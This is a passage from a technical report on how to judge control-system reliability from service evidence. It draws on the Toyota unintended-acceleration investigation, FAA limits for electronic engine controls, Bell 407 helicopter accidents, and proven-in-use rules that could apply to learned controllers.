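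The cause of a failure should be recorded as "suspected" until someone has examined the parts. Investigators also need parts from machines that have not failed, since an oddity in a failed unit may be just as common in working ones. In the Toyota inquiry, NHTSA obtained 20 Camrys for testing, nine from drivers who had complained and eleven with no reported incident.

### What drivers' complaints could show

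Toyota replaced the Camry's mechanical throttle linkage with an electronic system in the 2002 model year. After recalls and congressional hearings, NHTSA brought in NASA in March 2010 to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration. A search of complaints received since January 2000 found 9,701 relevant ones about 1998–2010 models of all makes, including 3,054 about Toyotas.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) explains why complaint counts cannot yield a failure rate. A driver who regains control is less likely to complain than one who crashes, and nobody knows either probability. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, and 900 drivers recover while 100 crash. If 1% of those who recover and 30% of those who crash complain, there will be 39 complaints, 77% of them involving crashes. If news coverage then raises the complaint rate among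 drivers who recover to 5%, there will be 75 complaints without any change in the cars. Among the real complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles, 58% of those from which the agency could tell the starting speed involved a crash.

Surveys can indicate how many incidents go unreported. According to the National Academies, NHTSA wrote to more than 1,800 owners of the 2007 Lexus ES 350, and about 600 replied. One in ten of those said they had experienced unintended acceleration. Even if none of the owners who didn't reply had, that would be about 3% of everyone contacted. NASA put the usual rate of complaints at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year. The gap exaggerates under-reporting in general, because the ES 350 had a known floor-mat problem and the survey asked about any past incident, but those differences are far too small to explain the whole gap.

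A real defect can appear in very few complaints. In January 2010 Toyota recalled about 2.3 million vehicles because friction could make the accelerator pedal stick. A year later, NHTSA had found only one complaint that it believed involved this fault, though it thought there might be others.

Publicity affected the complaint data in several ways. Of the complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas, 71% arrived after the company announced a floor-mat recall in October 2009. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars also rose, which a fault in Toyota's electronics cannot explain. People also began reporting older incidents. Over the decade, 64% of all complaints were made within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of unintended-acceleration complaints were made that soon, and 26% concerned incidents more than a year old. Analysts can check for the same pattern in any reporting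 system by comparing the dates of events and reports.

The effect was greatest for reports of deaths. NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal incidents in Toyotas in the decade before the October recall, and 39 more in the next five months. Half of those 39 concerned incidents more than two years old. By the end of 2010 there were 75 complaints, 22 of them about vehicles without an electronic throttle. The agency confirmed a cause in the vehicle, a trapped pedal, in only one of the 75.

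### Electronic against mechanical throttles

The Camry complaints initially appear to be evidence against the electronic throttle. The four model years with mechanical throttles, 1998 to 2001, drew 110 complaints, or about 27 per year. The next five model years, all with electronic throttles, drew 544, or about 109 per year.

Several other differences could have produced that gap. The figures are not adjusted for how many cars Toyota sold or how far people drove them. NHTSA opened a well-publicised investigation of the electronic throttle in 2004, which gave owners of the newer cars an extra reason to complain. The database search started in January 2000, when many of the 1998 and 1999 cars had already been on the road for a year or more. NASA found that reports of strong acceleration were most common in a car's first 10,000 miles, so for many of the older cars the search missed the period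 when complaints were most likely.

Toyota introduced electronic throttles on its other models at different times, which allows a broader comparison. NASA found that after the switch, complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for others and stayed level for the rest. This is evidence against a large effect common to all the electronic throttles, but reporting varied too much to exclude a small one.

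The circumstances of the incidents are more informative than the totals. Among Camrys with mechanical throttles, 75% of the reported crashes began at low speed when the driver was braking or apparently meant to, compared with 85% among the 2002–2006 cars with electronic throttles. Because this kind of crash was already typical of the mechanical cars, it needs an explanation that does not depend on electronics. NHTSA concluded that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, which does not rule out an electronic fault in a minority of the later crashes.

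Even a large difference in complaint rates may have nothing to do with the control system. In the 1980s, the Audi 5000 drew 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars built, compared with an average of 28 for all makes. The National Academies report that media attention contributed to the rate. Government investigators blamed drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and suspected that an unfamiliar pedal and seat layout made this mistake more likely. An electronic idle control that sometimes made the engine surge might also have startled drivers into making it. The Camry comparison has a similar complication, because the electronic throttle changed the feel of the accelerator, and testers thought this might make the two pedals harder to tell apart in the 2002 car.

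NHTSA could not use complaint rates to compare the two kinds of throttle. To do so, it would have needed the miles driven by each generation, an equal chance of a report from each, and a way to separate the throttle's effect from the effects of other changes to the car.

### Warranty returns

Warranty claims are a poor way to count failures, even though they come with part numbers and, in cars with electronic controls, with trouble codes that the computer stores when it detects a fault. More than half of the 429,000 claims related to a known defect in the Corolla's engine computer that could make the car stall. For the Camry, NHTSA sampled the claims on engine computers and found that only 2% appeared to concern throttle control.

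The investigators' main argument from these claims was about pairs of faults. The pedal had two position sensors, and the computer compared them. Two electrical faults could open the throttle wide without setting a code only if they occurred in the right order, each within a narrow range of resistance. Most faults would fall outside that range and be detected, so if undetected pairs were causing accidents, there should have been many more detected single faults. For the Camry's first 36,000 miles, NASA counted 249 repairs with pedal-related codes and 305 complaints of strong acceleration with braking problems. NASA took the shortage of repairs as evidence against an electronic cause.

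Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), a critique written for the firm Safety Research & Strategies, objects that the comparison needs two reporting rates that nobody knew. With 57 fewer complaints, the same rule would have pointed towards an electronic cause. The critique also lists ways a single fault can go unrecorded in the warranty data. For example, an intermittent loss of power may clear when the driver restarts the car, or a driver may assume the general-purpose "check engine" light indicates an emissions problem. It quotes complaints that the investigators had coded as poor braking even though the drivers described stopping normally.

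If 10% of double faults led to a complaint and 1% of single faults led to a coded repair, the same counts would mean 3,050 double faults and 24,900 single ones, the pattern NASA was looking for. If the rates were 5% and 50%, there would have been 6,100 double faults and only 498 single ones. The second case seems more realistic, because a detected pedal fault usually turned on a warning light and cut the engine's power, and the repair was free. But this is a judgement about drivers' behaviour, and the investigators had no data on it.

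Matching complaints to repairs on the same car is a better test, because it does not depend on how many owners complain. About 450 complaints described electronic-throttle Camrys accelerating at low speed when the driver was braking or meant to. NHTSA could match only eight of them to a throttle-related warranty claim, and in seven of those the repair was for something else. In 188 incidents involving the newer pedal sensors, it found no throttle-related codes. This is good evidence against faults that leave a code, but little evidence against those that do not.

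Warranty data also stop when coverage ends. NASA found that pedal-related repairs in older Camrys increased with mileage and then dropped between 30,000 and 40,000 miles. It could not tell whether the sensors had improved or the 36,000-mile warranty had run out. A sudden fall at a contractual limit is the usual sign of this problem, and dividing claims by the miles still under warranty corrects it. If 10,000 cars have a constant rate of one fault per million miles, and 80% of them leave the warranty at 36,000 miles, there will be 60 claims between 30,000 and 36,000 miles and 12 in the next 6,000. Covered miles also fall by 80%, from 60 million to 12 million, so the rate stays at one claim per million miles.

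A mechanic may replace a part that later passes every test. The part may have been sound, or it may have an intermittent fault that the tests did not trigger. The record should keep separate totals for parts removed, faults confirmed and parts with no fault found. A high share in the last group, or the same machine returning with the same symptom, suggests that the fault is somewhere else or that the tests are not demanding enough. For a learned controller, an ordinary bench test of the computer will usually find nothing, because the model's weights have not changed since it left the factory, so engineers have to replay the inputs that led to the failure.

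### Laboratory tests and hidden faults

The laboratory work could show whether a fault was physically possible, but not how often it occurred. NASA examined six cars bought from drivers who had complained. It exposed them to electrical interference well above certification levels, which made some engines slow or stall but never accelerate. Its analysts also searched more than 280,000 lines of software without finding a path to unintended acceleration. The National Academies note that all the software's tasks shared one large area of memory, which ruled out some automated analysis. NASA found no proof that the electronics caused the reported incidents, but said this did not rule them out as a cause.

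The investigation found one electronic fault. In a pedal from a driver who had complained, a tin whisker had connected the outputs of the two position sensors. Tin whiskers are hair-like crystals that grow from tin-plated surfaces and conduct electricity. Other pedals of the same type had whiskers in similar places but had not failed. Toyota and the investigators identified four failures of this kind in all.

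Tests on a 2005 Camry showed how such a fault could be missing from the records. If the short circuit formed while the car was running, the computer stored a code, turned on the warning light and limited the power. If it formed while the car was off, and the driver started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the computer stored no code. Disconnecting the battery erased existing codes, and they did not come back. In that state the car responded jerkily when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, and could reach full throttle, although releasing the pedal always closed the throttle. A count of stored codes would therefore miss some cases of a fault that the system could detect in others.

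Backups have a similar weakness, because one that nobody is using can fail without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the backup every τ hours, it will be out of action for a fraction of the time equal to about

λτ/2

as long as λτ is small. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault per 10,000 hours, a backup tested every 100 hours is unavailable 0.5% of the time, and one tested every 1,000 hours about 5% of the time. The log needs the date and result of every test, including the successful ones. Without them, a backup that has been dead for a year looks the same as one that works.

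### What crash recorders added

The strongest evidence about drivers' actions came from event data recorders, which store a few readings from just before a crash. NHTSA inspected 58 Toyota crashes in 2010. Six had no usable data, and twelve did not involve unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, one was caused by a floor mat trapping the pedal. The agency attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, or both pedals. In 29 of these the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the brakes came on only in the last second or so. In 35, pressure on the accelerator appeared steady or increasing.

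The brake reading is stronger evidence than the accelerator reading. The accelerator reading is a voltage from the pedal, so if a pair of sensor faults imitated a pressed pedal, the recorder would probably show a pressed pedal. The brake reading comes from a separate switch, and it contradicts the drivers who said they were braking. A recorder for a learned controller likewise needs data that is independent of the model's inputs. If it stores only what the model received, a corrupted sensor signal will look like a real event.

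The recorders also did not record mild impacts or incidents in which the driver recovered without a crash. The 2005 Camry, the model NASA studied most closely, stored no readings from before a crash. NASA also noted that neither the car nor a diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before an incident. When the inquiry ended, the U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering rules to require event recorders in all passenger vehicles.

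Trouble codes and recorders bias comparisons between architectures. An electronic throttle can log a fault that lasts a fraction of a second, while a mechanical cable that sticks briefly leaves no record unless the driver reports it. A count of stored codes would therefore show no faults for the mechanical throttle. A fair comparison requires analysts to count only events that would have been detected with either system, such as crashes or a loss of control that the operator noticed, and to use the extra electronic data for diagnosis.

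### Checking whether the fix worked

Records have to continue after a repair to show whether removing the suspected cause stopped the failures. During the 1980s and 1990s, many manufacturers fitted a lock that prevents drivers from shifting out of park without pressing the brake. According to the National Academies, complaints of unintended acceleration in car parks and driveways fell substantially as a result. The lock does not affect the throttle, so the drop is good evidence that many of the drivers who complained had been pressing the wrong pedal.

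After a 2007 investigation found that a rubber mat could trap the accelerator of the Lexus ES 350, Toyota recalled the mat. In August 2009 four people died in California in an ES 350 on loan from a dealer, when a mat designed for a different model trapped the pedal. The first recall covered only one mat, and the pedal could still catch on others. Toyota then reshaped the pedals and, on cars with push-button ignition, added software that lets the brake override the throttle. That software can help when something holds the accelerator down while the driver brakes, but it has no effect when the driver mistakenly presses only the accelerator. To judge whether the software worked, an analyst would have to count those two kinds of event separately, before and after the change.

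## Comparing single-channel electronic, mechanical and manual control

When engine makers began replacing hydromechanical controls with electronic ones, the FAA required the new controls to be at least as safe and reliable as the old ones. To apply that standard, it had to decide which failures to count, which aircraft's service record to use and how much credit to give a backup. Anyone comparing two kinds of control has to make the same choices.

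### Matching the mechanical record

The FAA's earlier rules relied on testing mechanical parts and inspecting them at set intervals. The FAA's *Compliance Criteria for 14 CFR §33.28, Aircraft Engines* (2001) explains that electronic parts are not well suited to that kind of inspection. The agency therefore asked for redundancy, self-monitoring and a calculation of how often the whole control would fail. It set a limit of one loss of power control per 100,000 engine hours, derived from the service record of hydromechanical controls.

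Early electronic controls had full redundancy in their most critical parts, and the FAA could accept later designs because they were similar to these early controls. Manufacturers then proposed designs with less redundancy, in which a single fault could significantly change the engine's power. The FAA would not accept these designs on similarity alone and required a safety analysis.

The limit came entirely from experience with transport aircraft. Engine makers for other aircraft argued that their electronics should only have to match the mechanical controls used in the same class of aircraft, and the FAA called this argument valid. It accepted one loss per 40,000 hours for small general-aviation aeroplanes. It kept the stricter limit for turbine helicopters, which in its view had shown a need for more dependable controls.

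For piston engines in small aeroplanes, the FAA's *Guidance Material for 14 CFR §33.28, Reciprocating Engines* (2003) introduced limits that depend on how many functions the electronics control, such as fuel, ignition or turbocharging. The FAA kept those limits in its 2014 guidance.

| Case | Limit | Per million engine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine engines | 1 loss per 100,000 hours | 10 |
| Small general-aviation aeroplanes, 2001 | 1 loss per 40,000 hours | 25 |
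| Piston engines, one electronic function | 1 loss per 66,667 hours | 15 |
| Piston engines, two functions | 1 loss per 33,333 hours | 30 |
| Piston engines, three or more functions | 1 loss per 22,222 hours | 45 |
| Transfers to a backup with reduced capability | 1 transfer per 20,000 hours | 50 |

The current limit is stricter than the 2001 figure for an electronic control that handles only fuel, but looser for one that handles three functions.

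The FAA set the piston limits by counting fuel and ignition failures in its own service difficulty reports and correcting for known under-reporting, though the guidance does not give the size of that correction. It also reviewed accident records, including those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It then discussed the results with manufacturers and compared them with the turbine limit, allowing for how critical each type of engine usually is, so the limits reflect judgement as well as measurement.

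The 2003 method assigns failure rates only to electrical and electronic parts, on the assumption that mechanical parts wear out progressively and do not fail at random. Manufacturers instead use engine tests to show that mechanical parts are durable. A complete control that meets the limit of 15 per million could therefore fail more often than that in service. The FAA's 2014 general guidance also covers mechanical, hydromechanical and pneumatic parts, but usually not the fuel pump. Comparing a rate calculated by the 2003 method with the full service record of a mechanical control would favour the electronics.

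### What counts as losing power control

The FAA's thresholds for loss of power control, described earlier, are 90% of the maximum rating for turbine engines and 85% for piston engines in small aeroplanes. The lower figure is based on an older technology, the magneto, which is an engine-driven generator that powers the spark plugs. Many piston engines have two magnetos, and the FAA had long accepted the power loss when one fails, which is usually no more than 15%.

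Power oscillations also count if they exceed a set amount, typically 10% of take-off power from peak to peak. A fault also counts if it leaves the engine unable to meet the rules on responding to changes in power. If oscillations caused by the control lead a crew to shut down an engine, the event counts regardless of their size.

A transfer to a backup does not count as a loss of power control if the engine remains adequately controllable. Suppose an electronic control fails 40 times in a million hours and its backup works 35 of those times, while a mechanical control with no backup fails ten times in the same number of hours. The electronic control has four times as many failures but half as many losses of power control. A comparison should report both figures, because failures matter more to the mechanics and losses of power control matter more to the passengers.

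The FAA limits how often transfers happen because flying on a reduced backup is harder. In a twin-engine helicopter, the crew can leave the affected engine at a fixed power and use the other one to manoeuvre. A single-engine helicopter has no second engine to use, so its backup normally has to meet the same handling rules as the main control. The FAA accepts designs in which the fuel flow freezes and the pilot has to select the backup, as long as this does not require exceptional skill.

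### How each kind of control fails

Recent accidents suggest that mechanical controls don't always fail gradually. In January 2024, an AS 350 B2 helicopter lost all engine power over Texas. NTSB (2025) found that a lever arm on the fuel control had broken from metal fatigue and starved the engine of fuel. Although fatigue is progressive, the pilot experienced a sudden loss of power. The following month, a Bell 47 lost power while spraying a field in California. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a slight leak and a large one in the helicopter's pneumatic air lines. In a control that uses air pressure as a signal, a leak can give the fuel unit a false reading, much as a faulty sensor can give a computer false data.

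Electronic controls can also fail suddenly. In November 2024, an AS350 B3 lost engine power 400 feet above a South African suburb, and the pilot made a hard forced landing. The Accident and Incident Investigations Division's *Aircraft Accident Report and Executive Summary* traces the loss to a failed capacitor on a power-supply board. The fault cut power to the stepper motor, and fuel stopped flowing to the engine.

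Manual control can fail through human error. In 2022, a Bell 407 pilot in California was taking a qualification test with a lineman suspended on a 60-foot line. The helicopter lost power at about 175 feet, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had accidentally selected idle. In 2024, another Bell 407 pilot mistook a false engine indication for a real failure, ruled out flying on and landed hard in poor light. The NTSB listed fatigue, time pressure and several simultaneous warnings as contributing factors.

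The table compares the main ways in which each architecture can fail.

| Failure mode | Single-channel electronic | Mechanical | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | A capacitor, connector or power supply fails | A fatigued lever breaks or an air line comes loose | The linkage breaks, or the pilot selects idle by mistake |
| Drift and wear | A sensor reading drifts or a contact corrodes | Worn cams, springs or seals slowly change the fuel flow | The linkage develops slack, or the pilot gets tired or out of practice |
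| Stuck output | The computer detects a serious fault and freezes the fuel valve | Dirt or a damaged part jams the valve | The pilot leaves the throttle fixed when the load changes |
| Plausible wrong signal | A sensor error stays within the accepted range | A leak gives the fuel unit a false pressure | The pilot acts on a false gauge reading |
| Human delay or error | The pilot is slow to take over or mishandles the backup | A mechanic adjusts the unit wrongly, or the pilot misjudges a power loss | The pilot adds fuel too late or adds too much |

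Drift is easier to catch in a mechanical control if mechanics inspect it on time. A stuck output is easier to catch in an electronic control, because the computer that freezes the valve can also turn on a warning. A plausible wrong signal is hard to catch in any of the three. The failure modes also overlap, because the electronic control still has a mechanical fuel valve and the manual backup may use the same one.

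### Two control failures on the Bell 407

The Bell 407 is a helicopter with a single Rolls-Royce Model 250 engine. In automatic mode, one computer sets the fuel flow through a hydromechanical fuel unit. In manual mode, the pilot sets it with the throttle, through the same unit but without the computer. At least three Bell 407s lost engine power between February and May 2003, and the engine control caused two of those losses.

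In the February accident, a helicopter carrying workers to an oil platform came down in the Gulf of Mexico, and two people drowned. The computer's stored data showed the engine running normally until it began to fail. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the engine failure to corrosion of the turbine blades. An analyst comparing types of control should exclude this accident from the count of control failures but keep the helicopter's hours in the exposure total.

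The accident on 27 March was the crash mentioned in the first section, which investigators linked to a potentiometer that measured the throttle angle for the computer. The helicopter was searching for debris from the space shuttle Columbia in Texas when it lost power in a 125-foot hover and fell into a forest, killing two people and seriously injuring three. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the FAA that May, reports that in a later engine test the signal varied between 39 and 98 degrees while the throttle was held at 55 degrees.

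The computer treated a throttle reading as a definite fault only if it exceeded 110 degrees. Every false reading was below that, so the computer did not turn on a warning or switch to manual mode. In manual mode, the same engine ran normally. The pilot had a working backup but would have had to work out that the automatic control had failed, switch to manual mode and wait for the power to recover. The NTSB warned that a pilot in a low hover might not have time to do this.

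A check on how fast the reading changed might have caught the fault, since a throttle cannot jump back and forth while nobody moves it. A second sensor, like the one in the Toyota pedals, would have given the computer another reading to compare. Rolls-Royce developed a ground test that could identify bad potentiometers and asked selected operators to run it once. The NTSB wanted every operator to repeat it at regular intervals. Repeated tests would not produce a warning in flight, but they would shorten the time a faulty part could stay in service.

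AIN's *Final Report* (2006) quotes the NTSB's eventual finding of a single-point failure of the potentiometer "in the hydro-mechanical fuel control unit". According to the Aviation Safety Network's database entry, which includes the NTSB's account, the part's insulation had broken down and the computer had stored no fault from the flight. The entry also shows that the potentiometer was a sensor for the electronic control and that the mechanical part of the unit worked. An analyst could easily misclassify the accident as a mechanical failure because the potentiometer was in a mechanical unit.

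The other control failure happened on 11 May, about 800 feet above the Gulf of Mexico. Warnings sounded for an electronic control failure and then for low rotor speed. The pilot, who had 8,300 hours of experience and was up to date with his emergency training, saw that the mode light still showed automatic. He selected manual and increased the throttle three times. Each time the helicopter swung to the right, which he did not recognise as a sign of rising power. The engine overheated and failed. He then entered autorotation, an unpowered descent in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning, and landed on the water. Nobody was hurt.

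Investigators found a short-circuited capacitor in the computer, which worked again when they removed the capacitor without replacing it. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a second letter to the FAA, explains why switching to manual control was difficult. The switch took 1.6 to 5.8 seconds, depending on altitude and power, and the pilot could not adjust the power during that time. Manual mode also had no protection against overheating. A cockpit gauge recorded five temperature peaks above the limit in 80 seconds, the highest at 1,102 degrees.

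The 2004 letter leaves open whether the pilot acted before the change was complete or the system failed to switch by itself as designed. In its final account, *Aviation Accident Summary FTW03FA148*, the NTSB says the short circuit put the fuel unit into manual mode. It names the capacitor as the cause and the pilot's actions as a contributing factor. In an earlier accident involving a similar control, the NTSB named the pilot's failure to follow procedures as the cause and a short in the wiring as a factor. An analyst who sorted accidents only by official cause would put the later one under electronics and the earlier one under pilot error, although each involved both.

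### Seven events and a disagreement

Investigators also reproduced the failure in a simulator. The rotor slowed at once, several warnings went off together, and they had to wait almost six seconds before changing the throttle had any effect. They found waiting counterintuitive and concluded that even pilots who had practised it would probably not wait in a real emergency.

The NTSB then found seven Bell 407 accidents and incidents in its own and the FAA's databases that appeared to start with a failure of the electronic control. In six of them, the pilot was unsure what had gone wrong and put the helicopter down instead of flying on in manual mode. The board concluded that manual mode was not an effective backup and asked the FAA to require one that was available immediately and did not overload the pilot. Rolls-Royce was already working on a backup inside the computer. In the 2018 New Zealand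 accident, a second channel in the computer did not prevent the fuel flow from freezing.

The NTSB had also asked the FAA to keep these helicopters out of combinations of height and speed from which a safe autorotation is unlikely. The FAA refused, saying that pilots already knew about this risk and that the helicopters' service history did not justify a mandatory restriction. The NTSB classified the response as unacceptable.

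Neither letter gives the fleet's total flight hours, so the seven events cannot settle the disagreement. If the fleet had flown a million hours, seven failures would be within the turbine limit of ten per million, although the 95% upper bound would be 13. With half a million hours, the rate would be 14 per million and the upper bound 26. The NTSB's case against the backup is stronger than its case about the failure rate, because the delay and the missing temperature protection are part of the design regardless of how many accidents occurred.

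### Including the backup in the failure rate

For a control with a backup, the rate at which power control is lost depends on three quantities. One is how often the primary control fails. Another is the detected fraction, c, the share of those failures that the system notices and responds to. The last is q, the chance that the backup or the pilot then fails to keep the engine under control. If every undetected failure leads to a loss,

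rate of loss = primary rate × [(1 − c) + c × q]

The term 1 − c covers undetected failures, such as the potentiometer failure in Texas. The term c × q covers failures that the system detects but the backup or pilot does not handle, such as the capacitor failure over the Gulf.

Suppose the primary control fails 50 times per million hours, which corresponds to the FAA's limit on transfers. If the system detects 95% of these failures (c = 0.95), it misses 2.5 and detects 47.5. If the backup or pilot then fails one time in five (q = 0.2), 9.5 of the detected failures also end in a loss, for a total of 12 per million hours. This total is slightly above the turbine limit but within the limit for a piston engine with one electronic function. If q is instead 6/7, as in the NTSB's seven events, the total is 43 per million hours.

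The detected fraction of 0.95 was not measured on the Bell 407's control. The FAA describes a default allowance of 2% to 5% for undetected faults in some analyses of fully redundant, dual-channel controls, and asks applicants to support the figure they use. A single channel cannot compare its readings with those of a second channel, so it has fewer ways to detect a plausible but wrong reading, and its detected fraction may well be lower.

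Better detection helps less when the backup is less reliable. With q at 0.2, perfect detection would lower the rate from 12 to 10 per million. With q at 6/7, it would make almost no difference, because most takeovers after a warning would fail. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 instead would reduce the rate from 12 to about 7 per million. Meeting the turbine limit with c at 0.95 requires a q of about 0.16 or less.

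The backup may also be unavailable when the pilot needs it. In the previous section's example, hidden faults made a backup unavailable about 5% of the time. With a 20% chance that the pilot fails, this raises q to 0.24 and the rate of loss to about 14 per million. Automatic backups can have hidden faults too. After an Airbus A340 incident in 2002, Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) asked regulators to ensure that the engine's control unit would switch to aircraft power if its own alternator failed.

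The formula overstates the risk from undetected failures, since a pilot may notice rough running and switch to manual without a warning. It understates the risk if it leaves out false alarms, each of which can force a pilot into a difficult and unnecessary transfer. It also applies to a learned controller with a monitor that hands over to a person or a simpler control, but c and q have to come from evidence about that monitor and that handover.

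### Why six in seven is too high

Accident databases miss most successful takeovers, much as the Toyota complaints under-represented drivers who regained control. If a pilot switches to manual control, flies to an airport and lands normally, the event may produce only a maintenance entry.

Suppose 100 controls fail and give a warning. Pilots take over successfully in 80 cases and make forced landings in 20, so the true value of q is 0.2. If 18 of the forced landings but only three of the successful takeovers enter a database, 18 of its 21 events, or six in seven, will be forced landings.

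More generally, let r be how many times likelier a forced landing is to enter the database than a successful takeover. The database shows odds of six to one. Dividing by r gives the true odds, and so

q = 6/(6 + r)

The table uses the same primary rate and detected fraction as before.

| Forced landings likelier to be in the database by a factor of | True q | Losses per million hours |
|---|---|---|
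| 1 | 0.86 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 20 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 5 |

The same seven events are consistent with a rate well below the turbine limit or with one more than four times the limit. The NTSB's letters and the FAA's guidance don't include a reporting factor for these helicopters. That factor is almost certainly above one, so 6/7 is better treated as a rough upper bound than as an estimate.

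The sample is also very small. Even if every event were equally likely to be in the database, a 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 0.42 to nearly 1. Some of the seven events may not belong in the calculation. The March crash involved an undetected fault, so if it was among the seven, it belongs in the 1 − c term and provides little evidence of how well pilots respond to warnings.

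Operators could measure q directly by recording every transfer to manual control, including the uneventful ones. They could also give pilots unannounced failures in a simulator. If 18 pilots in a row handled the failure correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that q was below 0.16 under those conditions. In service, q would probably be higher, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

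### What a fair comparison has to match

Ideally, a ranking of the three architectures would start from measured failure rates for a large fleet of each, but the FAA's guidance and the NTSB's letters do not supply these. The FAA's figures are limits for electronic controls, derived partly from mechanical experience, and the NTSB's are counts of accidents and incidents. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published an FAA reply reporting four in-flight shutdowns of BR700-715 airliner engines after electronic control failures in 2002, but without the engine hours, we cannot tell from this count whether the control was reliable.

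A rate is hard to define for manual control, and one measured where the pilot normally sets the power cannot be used where manual control is a backup. In normal use, exposure is measured in hours, and the record includes many small errors that the pilot corrects at once. Exposure for a backup is measured in takeovers, each of which begins with an emergency.

A reliable ranking would also need many failures. Suppose two fleets fly equal hours, and the first has seven failures and the second three. If their controls were equally reliable, chance alone would still give the first fleet at least seven of the ten failures 17% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference at 95% confidence, the fleets need around 60 failures between them. At rates of 10 and 20 failures per million hours, each fleet would have to fly two million hours.

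Even with that much data, the two fleets may do different kinds of flying. In the hypothetical fleets below, the electronic control has the lower failure rate in both kinds.

| | Electronic control | Mechanical control |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours, low-level work | 20 | 25 |
| Failures per million hours, passenger flights | 5 | 8 |
| Share of hours in low-level work | 80% | 20% |
| Overall failures per million hours | 17 | 11.4 |

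The mechanical control has the better overall failure rate only because its fleet does less of the demanding work. To correct for this, the analyst applies each control's rates for demanding and less demanding flying to the same mix of the two. If half the hours were of each kind, the electronic control would have 12.5 failures per million hours and the mechanical one 16.5.

An aircraft's mission also affects what happens after a failure. A pilot in high cruise might have time to diagnose an erratic throttle signal, but the same fault in a 125-foot hover killed two people. Accident rates therefore exaggerate the unreliability of controls used in aircraft that often fly low. Counting all losses of power control, not just those that end in accidents, removes much of this effect, provided that operators also report the harmless ones.

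A comparison needs to match the age of each part, because parts of the same helicopter can have different ages. When the Bell 407 ditched in May 2003, its airframe had flown about 3,360 hours and its engine 5,254. Its fuel unit had 3,573 hours in total, including 1,473 since an overhaul. A comparison based on airframe hours would misstate the wear on the engine and the fuel unit. It could also pair new electronic controls with mechanical ones near the end of their lives.

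The reliability of both mechanical and electronic controls depends on maintenance. The FAA's approach to mechanical controls relied on inspection to find worn parts before they failed. In the South African accident, which involved an electronic control, the maintainers had not carried out the manufacturer's service bulletin addressing a weakness in the power supply. That failure counts when measuring how reliable controls are as operators actually maintain them. An analyst measuring reliability when operators follow the manufacturer's instructions should report the failure separately, and do the same for failures of mechanical controls that missed inspections.

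The era of the data matters because designs and production methods change while a product's name stays the same. The computer in the May 2003 accident dated from 1998 and went back to its manufacturer in 2000 for an update to the way it changed to manual mode. Its circuit board came from the original supplier, and the computer's manufacturer said that a later supplier's boards were more reliable. Combining all the hours flown with that model would be misleading because it would mix several versions. It would be equally misleading to compare early electronic controls with mechanical ones that had already had decades of improvement.

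The AS 350 is promising for a matched comparison because operators have flown similar airframes with mechanical and electronic engine controls. An analyst could look for companies that used both over the same years and for the same work. Even then, operators may send the electronically controlled B3 on harder flights because it is known for its performance at high altitude and in hot weather.

A comparison meant to isolate the hardware should use crews whose training matches in content as well as in hours, because a fleet whose pilots regularly practise changing to manual may have a much lower q than another fleet with identical controls. The company that operated the ditched Bell 407 had a simulator that reproduced the delay in changing to manual, but not every operator of these helicopters had one, and some did not require practice in flight. If the analyst instead wants to predict accidents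 in a particular fleet, the comparison should reflect the training that fleet's pilots actually receive.

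## Deciding which service evidence carries over to a learned controller

A company that fits a learned controller to an existing engine may have millions of hours of service records for the old controller, and may also have records of the same trained model running in another machine. Regulators and standards bodies have rules for using past service to support a new approval, and conventional products often fail to meet them. Most of these rules' conditions are harder to meet with a trained model, but one is easier.

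### The rules for conventional products

Under DO-178B, airborne software whose failure would be most dangerous must meet 66 objectives for planning, development, verification and related work. Developers can offer service history as an alternative way to meet some of them. Ferrell and Ferrell list six factors that determine whether that history is acceptable: control over software versions, effective problem reporting, the stability of the software, the relevance of the old environment to the new one, the actual error rate, and the effect of modifications.

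About 60% of the objectives concern verification, and years of use can partly replace testing. But a service record gives no direct evidence of how the developers planned the software or controlled its quality. Committees of regulators and industry experts tried and failed to agree on which objectives service history could cover and how long the service should last.

The environment condition alone can rule out most of a service record. In an example from Ferrell and Ferrell, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only ten do work similar to the proposed new use. If all the copies run equally often, 1,000 of a million service hours would count.

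IEC 61508 and its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, call this kind of argument "proven in use". Both calculate the required hours with the formula for an upper confidence bound, but at different confidence levels. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, works through an example with a limit of one dangerous failure per ten million hours. For that limit, IEC 61508 requires 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%. ISO 26262 uses 70% confidence, which requires only 12 million. A product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of completing 12 million hours without a failure, compared with 5% for 30 million.

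ISO 26262 grades car safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most critical. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the proven-in-use limits as one incident per billion hours for ASIL D and ten per billion for ASIL C. Demonstrating these limits at 70% confidence takes 1.2 billion failure-free hours for ASIL D and 120 million for ASIL C. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need 82 years for ASIL D and about eight for ASIL C.

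Other rules set fixed periods. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a European railway standard, EN 50129, that recommends one million hours and at least two years of experience for its two highest safety levels. European guidance on air-traffic software, which Mutuel and colleagues compare with the aviation standards, specifies a year without failure at its second-highest level and does not allow service history as evidence at its highest level.

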